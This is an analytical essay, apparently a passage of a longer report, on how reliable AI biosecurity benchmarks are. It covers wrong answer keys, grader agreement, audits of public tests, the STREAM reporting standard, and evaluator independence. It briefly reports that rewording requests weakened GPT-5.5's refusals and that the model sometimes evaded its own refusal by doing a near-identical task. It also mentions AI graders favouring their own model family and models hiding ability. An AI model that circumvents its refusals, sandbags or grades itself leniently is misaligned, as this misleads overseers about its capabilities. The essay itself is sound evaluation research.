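*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the test of that name, describes a much harsher filter. A short-answer question was kept only if every AI model tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. If the models could answer 80% of the sound questions, this filter would raise the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. Error rates from that test are therefore a poor guide to the error rate in SecureBio's.

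### Consensus or ambiguity

SecureBio attributes the low expert scores to individual virologists often missing the consensus recorded in the answer key, which it says models have pieced together from papers, online forums and patents. Alternatively, experts may score low because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

Ambiguous questions could also produce the models' lead over the experts. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and 70% of virologists prefer the first. If three virologists set the answer key by majority vote, they will choose the more popular answer about 78% of the time. An individual virologist will then match the key on about 61% of such questions, while a model that always gives the more popular answer will match it on about 78%, even though its advice is no better.

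SecureBio could distinguish the two explanations by showing experts the answer key after they had answered. If most of them said they had overlooked something, that would support the consensus explanation. If they still defended their own answers, the questions would look ambiguous.

Experts sometimes change their minds in this way. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled a set of examples separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and reached full agreement on nearly all of them. In 69% of the changes, an expert switched to the label for a contradiction, which suggests that one expert had noticed a problem the other had missed. But discussion can also lead to agreement because one person gives way, so SecureBio would do better to collect each virologist's opinion of the answer key in private.

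In several cases during the review of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer knew of something essential for confirming an answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This makes SecureBio's explanation more believable, because it shows that a correct answer can look wrong to a competent specialist.

SecureBio also found that models consistently gave answers that differed from a few of its answer keys, but it doesn't report how many or how it resolved the differences. Those keys may be wrong. Another possibility is that the virologists learned something in the lab that contradicts the published literature, in which case models trained on that literature would give the same wrong answer.

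*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found the same pattern in six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a selection from the graduate-level science test GPQA. Weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. The researchers assumed that the key was correct and that the models had been misled by well-designed wrong options, but a wrong key would also produce this pattern.

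### Measuring agreement

Three kinds of agreement matter for a withheld test:

- **Agreement on the key** is how often experts independently reach the keyed answer, or accept it on review.
- **Agreement between human graders** is how often two people give the same mark to the same response.
- **Agreement between an automated grader and humans** is how often a program or AI model gives the mark that a specialist would give.

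For SecureBio's multiple-response tests, experts need to agree only on the answer key, because a program can compare the selected statements with the correct ones. A test with written answers also needs good grading.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two people agree, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

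Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 responses and each pass 70 of them.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 60 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 20 |

The graders agree on 80 of the 100 responses, so pₒ is 0.80. If each had passed 70% of the responses at random, both would have passed a response 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would have failed it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the graders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

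Kappa depends heavily on how many responses pass. If two graders agreed on 80 of 100 responses and each passed half of them, kappa would be 0.60. If each passed 90, it would be −0.11. This matters on very hard tests, where few responses pass. Two graders who each passed 14% of answers at random would agree 76% of the time, so 76% agreement at that pass rate would be no better than chance. Readers need the pass rates as well as the agreement figure.

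Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing grades and part marks. In *MIRROR* (2026), a study of how well AI models judge their own abilities, five people labelled 600 items. All five agreed on 85.5% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.851. In another check, a human and an automated system agreed on 84.1% of 220 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.743. All 35 disagreements occurred because a program failed to extract the model's response correctly, so better software could have removed them without changing the answer key.

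None of these measures shows that the graders are right. Two people who follow the same faulty rubric can have a kappa of 1.

### Human and automated graders

In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask test makers to state how many people graded each response, whether the graders knew who or what had written it, and how they settled disagreements. In an invented example, three experts grade each response without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their scores differ on 23% of questions. They discuss these and exclude the 7% of responses they still can't agree on. Test makers should publish how many responses they exclude, because unusual but correct answers are probably among the most likely to cause disputes.

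In Reflection AI's 20-person uplift study, one specialist marked every participant's plan, so the study could not measure agreement between graders. One plan earned about 85% of its group's points, so a second grader's score for that plan could have changed the result considerably.

Simple grading programs can make crude mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine questions from six tests that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently answered wrongly. On one of the tests, PHYBench, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal. Grading mistakes explained 40 of the 56 apparent failures on that test.

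AI graders can recognise equivalent answers but have their own weaknesses. Reflection used three AI graders (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B) for World-Class Biology, the 96-question test with written answers. Each grader compared the response with a reference explanation and an expert-written rubric, which listed the content a good answer needs and the scientific errors to look for. A response counted as correct if at least two graders accepted it.

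A majority vote removes many isolated mistakes. If each of three jurors independently misjudged 10% of responses, the majority would misjudge 2.8%. If all three made the same mistakes, the error rate would stay at 10%. AI models often learn from similar data, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

All three jurors were among the 13 models that Reflection tested, so each helped to grade its own answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise responses from their own model family and score them more favourably. One biased juror can't pass a bad answer alone, which limits the problem. Still, the highest scorer, Kimi K3, comes from the same family as one of the jurors. Reflection could have avoided this possible bias by choosing jurors that it wasn't testing.

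Reflection's description of the test gives no figure for agreement between the jury and human specialists. On a hard test, even a moderately lenient jury can inflate scores a lot. For example, if a model answers 30% of questions correctly and the jury also accepts 20% of its wrong answers, it scores 44%. Reflection also doesn't say who graded the PhD-level biologists behind the 14% reference score. If those graders were stricter than the jury, part of the models' lead comes from the grading.

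A test maker can check an AI grader by asking specialists to mark a random sample of the same responses. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts mark 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate with the AI grader's at about 0.8 on average. A high correlation doesn't rule out leniency, because a grader that scores every response ten points higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. For pass-or-fail grading, the most useful figures are the share of bad answers the grader accepts and the share of good answers it rejects.

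### Audits of public tests

Outside researchers can check the answer keys of public tests, and several groups have done so for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote both tests, so the results give some idea of how often experts write faulty questions.

GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. GPQA Diamond contains the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection should remove many wrong answer keys, because two people reached the keyed answer independently. Those experts necessarily score 100% on the selected questions, so their score can't serve as a baseline.

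For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), other experts reviewed worked solutions to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers on seven (3.5%), which the researchers marked as unreliable. One of GPQA's original checkers had already expressed doubt about several of these seven. The makers of a withheld test could publish how many of its questions reviewers have recorded doubts about.

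Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are much higher. Its reviewers did not have to fully verify answers that would take more than five minutes to check. The test's makers later carried out more thorough checks. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used an AI agent and independent specialists to examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked the whole test (2026, *HLE-Verified*), and Ansari and colleagues examined part of its physics section.

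| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test's makers | A sample of 200 | Experts disputed an estimated 15.4% |
| The test's makers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter was enough |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted about 30% of answers and supported about 50%; the rest depended on interpretation |
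| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 in physics that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | 86 had a faulty question or answer |

Much of the variation comes from different standards. The makers counted 18% or 25% of the questions in the same subset as disputed, depending on whether one dissenting expert was enough. They also let question writers respond to criticism. A writer might supply evidence that the reviewer had missed, but might also talk the reviewer out of a valid objection.

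The figure in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* is the share of answers that FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse relied on published literature, but some of the questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a few of the answers it rejected may be right.

In the results from Zhai and colleagues, some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many other questions remained unresolved, so the results don't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 38% of the answers wrong. If biology and medicine questions failed that check as often as questions in general, about 28% of their answers were wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

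Corrections raised models' scores on the whole test by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. On questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. However, they used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the experts relied on the models' suggestions, the new answer key would favour models.

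Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so the 86 faulty questions they found among 98 don't give the error rate for the whole physics section. At least 86 of the section's 202 text-only questions (43%) were faulty by the physicists' strict standards. They counted a question as faulty if it left out an assumption needed to determine the answer.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language AI model, describes an audit of 15 sets of test questions that examined every question missed by at least one strong model. The auditors acknowledge that this method can't detect faults in questions where every model's answer matched the answer key. On those questions, the models may have made the same mistake as the question writer.

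Ansari and colleagues also studied CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems. Its answer key is withheld, so physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the problems. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3% on the full test but scored 82.6% against the physicists' answers, before the physicists had corrected any of the questions. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, its overall score would have been about 66%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official key they couldn't establish whether the official answers or the grading caused the low score.

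SecureBio could arrange a similar check without sharing its answer key by giving a few vetted virologists only the questions, but this would expose the hazardous material to more people.

### How wrong keys affect scores

If a proportion e of the keys is wrong, and nobody matches a wrong key by luck or by making the same mistake, then

Score = (1 − e) × true accuracy

This assumes that test-takers are equally accurate whether a question's answer key is right or wrong. If 10% of the keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%.

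| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | Share of lost marks caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Wrong answer keys therefore matter most for the strongest models. A score of 81% can lead readers to overestimate how much the model could still improve, because almost half of the answers marked wrong are correct.

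The same 10% would change a low score little. The virologists' average of 22.1% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 25%. The virology key could be much worse than that, but GPT-6 Astra matched it on 55.8% of questions, so at most about 44% of the key's answers are wrong, unless the model shares some of the question writers' mistakes. If 44% were wrong, the formula would give the virologists a true accuracy of only about 40%. Wrong answers in the key are therefore unlikely to explain the virologists' low scores on their own, though this calculation does not rule out ambiguous questions as a cause.

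Test makers can estimate the highest meaningful score and publish it. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, does this with a sample of 197 clips. One listener's judgments implied that 97.1% of the dataset's labels were correct, so a system that scored much higher would be reproducing labeling errors. The researchers call the figure an estimate, not a firm ceiling, and the listener was wrong about three of the clips.

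For a withheld test, specialists could recheck a random sample of questions, including some that every model appears to answer correctly. If they found ten wrong keys among 100 questions, the error rate for a large test would probably be between 5% and 18%, so a perfect test-taker would score between 82% and 95%.

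## Audits of what developers report

Outsiders can use expert scores, item statistics and accounts of answer checking only if developers publish them. In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues released STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to show developers what to include in a system card and help readers see what was missing.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, its construction and grading, the methods for drawing out the model's full ability, the model's results, the baseline, and the developer's conclusions. Three authors separately expanded an earlier checklist and merged their drafts. The team then revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

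A reader applies the criteria to each test in a system card and awards one point, half a point or nothing for each. Half a point requires a set of minimum details, and a full point requires all or most of a longer list. Details count only if they are in the system card, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the test maker's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a system card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full points throughout.

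### Baselines, answer keys and graders

The table summarises the criteria that matter most for judging a withheld test.

| Subject | Minimum for half a point | Further details for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Expert participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment methods and any likely bias |
| Expert scores | A summary such as the mean | Margin of error, reason for choosing that summary, and differences between the human and AI versions of the test |
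| Experts' working conditions | Time limit and permitted resources | Incentives and the time experts actually spent on a typical question |
| Answer key | The test designers' affiliation, plus the key writers' qualifications if the developer wrote or changed the key | Checks on the key and treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Human graders' agreement | Some indication of how far they agreed | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, or a reason why none is suitable |
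| Automated grader's agreement | Whether anyone compared it with human experts or another automated grader | The level of agreement, or a reason for not making the comparison |
| Example question | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the question is typical in difficulty and relevance to the threat |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with an invented example. In the baseline example, 15 experts with PhDs have eight hours to complete a test and can use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus that rises with their score. They average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, and 14 of them rate their effort at least 8 out of 10. These details would show a reader that the experts had good reason to try and that their average is uncertain by about ten points either way.

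Real system cards often contain much less. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra leaves out the time limit and tools for three of its four expert baselines, so it would not earn even half a point for working conditions on those tests.

Some of the criteria are easy to satisfy. A developer can get half a point for writing that its graders agreed closely, without giving a number. It can get a full point for an automated grader that nobody has checked, if it explains why. These rules are reasonable for a disclosure standard, but they mean a reader has to check the explanation as well as the points.

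None of the 28 criteria requires statistics on the difficulty or discrimination of the questions as a whole. The only difficulty figure in the standard is for the example question. A developer could therefore get full points for its report on a test whose hardest questions fail to separate strong experts from weak ones.

In the redacted example described at the start, McCaslin and colleagues black out about 600 words of protocol steps and 450 words of containment procedures in the model answer, but leave the word counts so readers can see how long a good answer is.

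The example's difficulty label, the 54th percentile, only ranks the question against others in the same test. A question at the 54th percentile is very hard if experts answer between 5% and 15% of attempts correctly on every question, but easy if they answer between 85% and 95% correctly. The percentage of experts who got the example right would be more informative, and McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to give a pass rate instead of a percentile. Developers should also state whether the figure comes from experts or AI models, because the two may find different questions hard.

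### Conditions for leaving out a human baseline

McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline to fall into two categories. The first is that testing people may be infeasible because of cost, legal limits or safety. In one of their examples, export controls would restrict a developer to recruiting "US persons" and delay the study by six to 12 months. The second is that human scores may be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models have already far surpassed the experts.

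The developer must provide another reference point. If its model is well behind the best available, it can give a stronger model's score. It can also ask specialists what score would worry them, preferably through a Delphi process, in which a panel answers in several rounds and considers the group's responses between rounds. In another invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and a score above 65% is highly concerning.

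OpenAI's survey of 14 experts for its SHP2 mutation test resembles this option. To get full points, OpenAI would also have to explain why no specialists took the test and describe the main uncertainties in using the survey's threshold.

Readers can use expert scores to check a developer's threshold, and repeating an existing score takes almost no effort. This remains true even though developers could now often argue that human scores are uninformative because models beat the expert references on all of SecureBio's main question sets. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons between models.

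### Hazardous details and flawed tests

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the system card. The rule also covers sensitive methods, such as techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Developers can therefore withhold dangerous material without using secrecy to excuse poor documentation.

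However, McCaslin and colleagues require only that the attestation be relevant to the omitted information, and they don't say what the independent party should check. A short statement that an institute has seen the questions might satisfy the rule even if nobody there tried to answer them.

STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn high marks for a nearly worthless test by openly reporting that one biologist wrote the answer key, nobody checked it, and three tired experts had two minutes for each question. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Still, readers of that report could tell that they should ignore the result, which they couldn't if the developer had published only the score.

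Two of the eight authors, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, worked at SecureBio. Their experience writing private tests probably helped make the standard practical. But SecureBio also had an interest in the outcome, because the attestation rule lets developers use its tests without losing points for keeping the questions secret. The rule is well justified regardless of who benefits, though a standard written only by people who don't sell tests might have required more evidence about the questions.

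### The comparison of three system cards

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had also worked on STREAM, but none was at SecureBio. The developers had published the cards between April and June, before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to meet the standard.

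Reed and colleagues' sample favoured the more open companies. They chose relatively detailed model cards from developers that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about these tests to compare.

For most tests, two analysts separately graded every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Because of time constraints, only one analyst did the initial grading for Gemini. All three authors then discussed the grades and settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote. They sent their draft grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing them.

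This is a careful procedure, but Reed and colleagues do not report how often the two analysts agreed before the discussion. That figure would have shown how much the grades depend on the grader, which matters because Reed and colleagues themselves think reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

Not all 28 criteria can apply to a typical test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either human graders or an automated one, and either gives a human baseline or explains its absence. That leaves 23. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each from any of the cards, they found that:

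- developers had fully met eight criteria at least once,
- they had partly met another eight, and
- no developer had met the other seven, even partly.

The total of 16 criteria at least partly met combines the strengths of all three cards, so it overstates how well any one of them did. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19.

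All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but none of their cards gave both expert scores and labelled confidence intervals. Google DeepMind left out the expert scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the labelled intervals, so each could have improved its card by following a competitor's example.

None of the cards included an example question. Developers may have worried about revealing hazardous material or contaminating the test, but OpenAI had already published a redacted question in a 2024 study of biological threats. Reed and colleagues recommend the same approach.

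The developers also left out full details of how they drew out the models' abilities, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. The second omission affects expert baselines because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can compare a model with the average expert or with the top fifth, whichever gives the more convenient answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers register their thresholds in advance with a credible outside party. Reed and colleagues would let developers revise the thresholds later, as long as the original expectations were public.

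#### Gemini's missing expert scores

In Google DeepMind's system card, Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on each of six chemical and biological tests. The results show that Google's models were improving, but not whether they had become as good as specialists.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from three existing publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The table had seemed to show modest progress, but with the expert scores added, it suggested that the model was at or above expert level on every test. Google could have included these scores without testing anyone.

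The added chart was also flawed, however, because of the mismatch in virology formats described earlier. Reed and colleagues disclosed the mismatch in a caption, as STREAM requires, but a developer could mislead readers in the same way by copying a baseline from another paper without checking the format.

#### Anthropic's 33-question test

The card for Claude Opus 4 included a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the card, its 33 questions covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them usable.

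As mentioned earlier, it is unclear whether the questions mostly test recall. A high score on questions about published facts would be much less alarming than the same score on questions that require planning, since anyone can look up the facts. Reed and colleagues also point out that the questions might be open-ended or have precise answers, and that a good response might be a broad summary or a detailed technical explanation.

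The test's small size adds to the uncertainty. With 33 questions, each is worth about three percentage points, and a model that scored 70% could plausibly average anywhere from 53% to 83% on a much larger set of similar questions. A developer would therefore have trouble using such a test to show that one model is slightly better or worse than another, or just below an expert.

A single redacted question would use up only 3% of the test and, if typical, would settle most doubts about format.

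### Later reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and planned to update it, but neither a second version nor a later comparison of system cards against the standard appears to have come out by December 2026. The 2025 results are therefore old, and Reed and colleagues had already noticed that reporting was becoming more detailed.

OpenAI has also published its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, also from OpenAI, summarises what the company thinks evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the available resources and the checks on the results. The summary overlaps with STREAM but does not specifically mention expert baselines, answer keys or example questions, so an evaluator could follow it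 closely and still leave readers unsure whether the test was hard.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that participants at a meeting of the international network of such government institutes still saw open questions about what evaluators should share and how flexible their report templates should be.

### Evidence from outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check things that readers of a developer's report cannot. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that third-party assessments may confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

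SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is an example of what outside testing can add. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of the model for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three of its PhD scientists also questioned the model for about 22 hours and found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals.

The staff also read what the model wrote after refusing. On a protein design test, it sometimes declined a task, then carried on with a slightly different one and produced answers that earned credit on the original. The refusal rate alone would therefore have understated how helpful the model was to a wrongdoer. SecureBio also reported that frequent refusals made some protein design results hard to interpret, and that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards.

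SecureBio described its expert baseline less completely. It placed GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile of experts on four of its question sets, but its results section does not state how many experts took each set or how many questions they typically answered. In a chart caption, SecureBio notes an exception on World Class Bio, where the model did not outperform one expert who had answered only two questions. SecureBio had good reason to give little weight to a result based on so few questions.

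SecureBio was independent of OpenAI in this assessment, but it had written the tests itself. Its report is good evidence that GPT-5.5 achieved the published scores. Readers would need a statement from specialists outside SecureBio as evidence that the answer keys are correct.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Outside evaluators have also set rules for themselves. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. SecureBio, a member, helped write it. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the network's launch event, shows how few people work in this field, as it lists Nedungadi of SecureBio and STREAM among the speakers.

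SecureBio explains how it applies AEF-1:

- **Access.** It asks for versions of a model both with and without safeguards, reports which ones it received, and tells readers if its access was inadequate.
- **Money.** It sometimes accepts payment from developers to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses whether it did so and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- **Control.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
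- **Redaction.** Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate. This makes it harder for a developer to quote only the favorable parts. STREAM's attestation rule protects less against this because the attestation appears in the developer's own system card.

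Critics think AEF-1 is too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

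To illustrate these gaps, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that the company won't invite him to evaluate its next model if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with this fear, which seems right as long as companies choose their evaluators. A rule against payment for good results doesn't help if an evaluator's future work depends on staying on good terms with the company.

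In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes staff moving between the forum's members and AI companies. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties make disclosure more important, but they don't show that any particular assessment was biased, and people who have worked at AI companies may understand the systems better. SecureBio has its own conflict of interest policy in addition to AEF-1, so its practice may not have all the gaps in the standard.

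The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar them from having other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers, so whether it could meet this condition would depend on how much it earns from the licences and whether the forum would count them as separate business.

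Other proposals would change who pays or chooses evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, they would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

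### What an attestation leaves to trust

Government institutes avoid some of these problems because they don't need the developers' money. But they may still need the developers' cooperation to see a model before release, and they may lack specialists of their own. For example, SecureBio works under contract for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the centre vouched for a SecureBio test, readers would need to know whether anyone from SecureBio had advised the centre.

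AISI, a government body, has written that independent evaluations can verify companies' claims, but that the science is too immature for these evaluations to certify a system as safe.

Reed and colleagues note that developers already share many details of their tests with government institutes. The public benefits only if the institutes publish what they found. Readers also need to know about unfavourable findings. If a developer showed its test to three outside parties and published a statement from the only one that approved, the statement would be true but misleading. An agreement to publish, made before the review starts, would prevent this.

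The most useful attestation would describe the checks in enough detail for readers to weigh them. Suppose an institute reported that it chose 50 questions at random and had two outside virologists work out the answers together without seeing the key, and that they matched the key on 46. Readers would know that qualified people can reach the keyed answer on roughly 81% to 97% of the test's questions. They would still have to trust the institute to choose good virologists and report the count honestly, but they would not have to guess whether a low expert average came from a bad key. If the institute wrote only that it had "reviewed the test materials and found them appropriate", readers would have to trust its judgment entirely.

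## Comparing test scores with evidence from outside the test

Even a hard test with a correct answer key may measure something that has little to do with danger. Outsiders can look for signs of this in the same models' results on other tests and in experiments where people attempt laboratory work with an AI system's help.

### A common scale for many tests

An outsider can estimate how hard a withheld test is for AI models without seeing any questions, as long as several models have known scores on both that test and others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 38 tests and 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

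Score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is a model's overall capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula is the two-parameter model applied to a whole test instead of a single question. Scores rise steeply as models improve if all the questions are about equally hard, and slowly if the test mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

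Ho and colleagues used a standard curve-fitting program to find the values that best matched the known scores. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

A reader can place the Virology Capabilities Test on the same scale by hand, using the scores of o1 (35%) and o3 (43.8%):

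1. Convert each score to ln(score / (1 − score)), which reverses σ. This gives −0.62 for o1 and −0.25 for o3.
2. Divide the difference between these numbers, 0.37, by the models' difference in capability, 0.23. The slope is about 1.6.
3. Divide o3's shortfall of 0.25 by the slope to get 0.16, and add this to o3's capability. The test's difficulty is about 2.67.

By this estimate, a model about as capable as GPT-5 would get half the questions right. The slope is much less certain than the difficulty. Replacing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6%, capability 1.97) halves the slope to 0.8 but moves the difficulty only to 2.8. The calculation also assumes that SecureBio tested the same model versions, at the same settings, as those on the scale.

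The virologists' average of 22.1% corresponds to a capability of 1.2 with the shallower slope, which is below Claude 2, and 1.9 with the steeper one, which is roughly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More scores would narrow this range, and SecureBio has tested enough models to make a proper estimate.

A clearly positive slope is useful evidence that a withheld test's answer key isn't mostly random. The fit can also expose odd results. A model that scores far below its predicted level may be refusing questions, hiding its ability, or just weak in the subject. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a programming test and fall short on one that uses images.

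However, the fit can't distinguish a hard test from a flawed one. Suppose a test has a true difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, but 30% of its answer key is wrong. A model with a capability of 2 would score 35% instead of 50%, and a model with a capability of 3 would score 62% instead of 88%. Fitting these two scores gives a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 1.1, so the errors make the test look harder than it is and its questions look more varied than they are. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have done well.

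The method uses average scores because results on individual questions are unavailable for many tests, so it can't identify which questions are bad. It also summarises each model's results as a single number. If that number predicted virology scores perfectly, the virology test would add little to what was already known from a model's other results. A poor fit might mean that the test measures specialised knowledge, or only that its scores are noisy.

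SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that combines its test results using the same method as Epoch AI's general index, which grew out of this work. If SecureBio also published the fitted difficulty and slope of each test, readers could see which tests still separate strong models. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a test in two effectively doubles its weight. This might matter more for SecureBio's index than for a general one, because several SecureBio tests share a format, and any quirk of that format could count several times.

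Researchers with access to individual results can do more detailed analysis. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, applied item response theory to biology tests. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. That relevance is still a theory, and the scores cannot confirm it.

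### Uplift on question sets and in the laboratory

Uplift studies provide more direct evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 scored 27.7% on the virology test. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Across eight groups of tasks, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

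The participants often did worse than the models would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% and experts scored 32.5%. AI access also made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices averaged 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the most important scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

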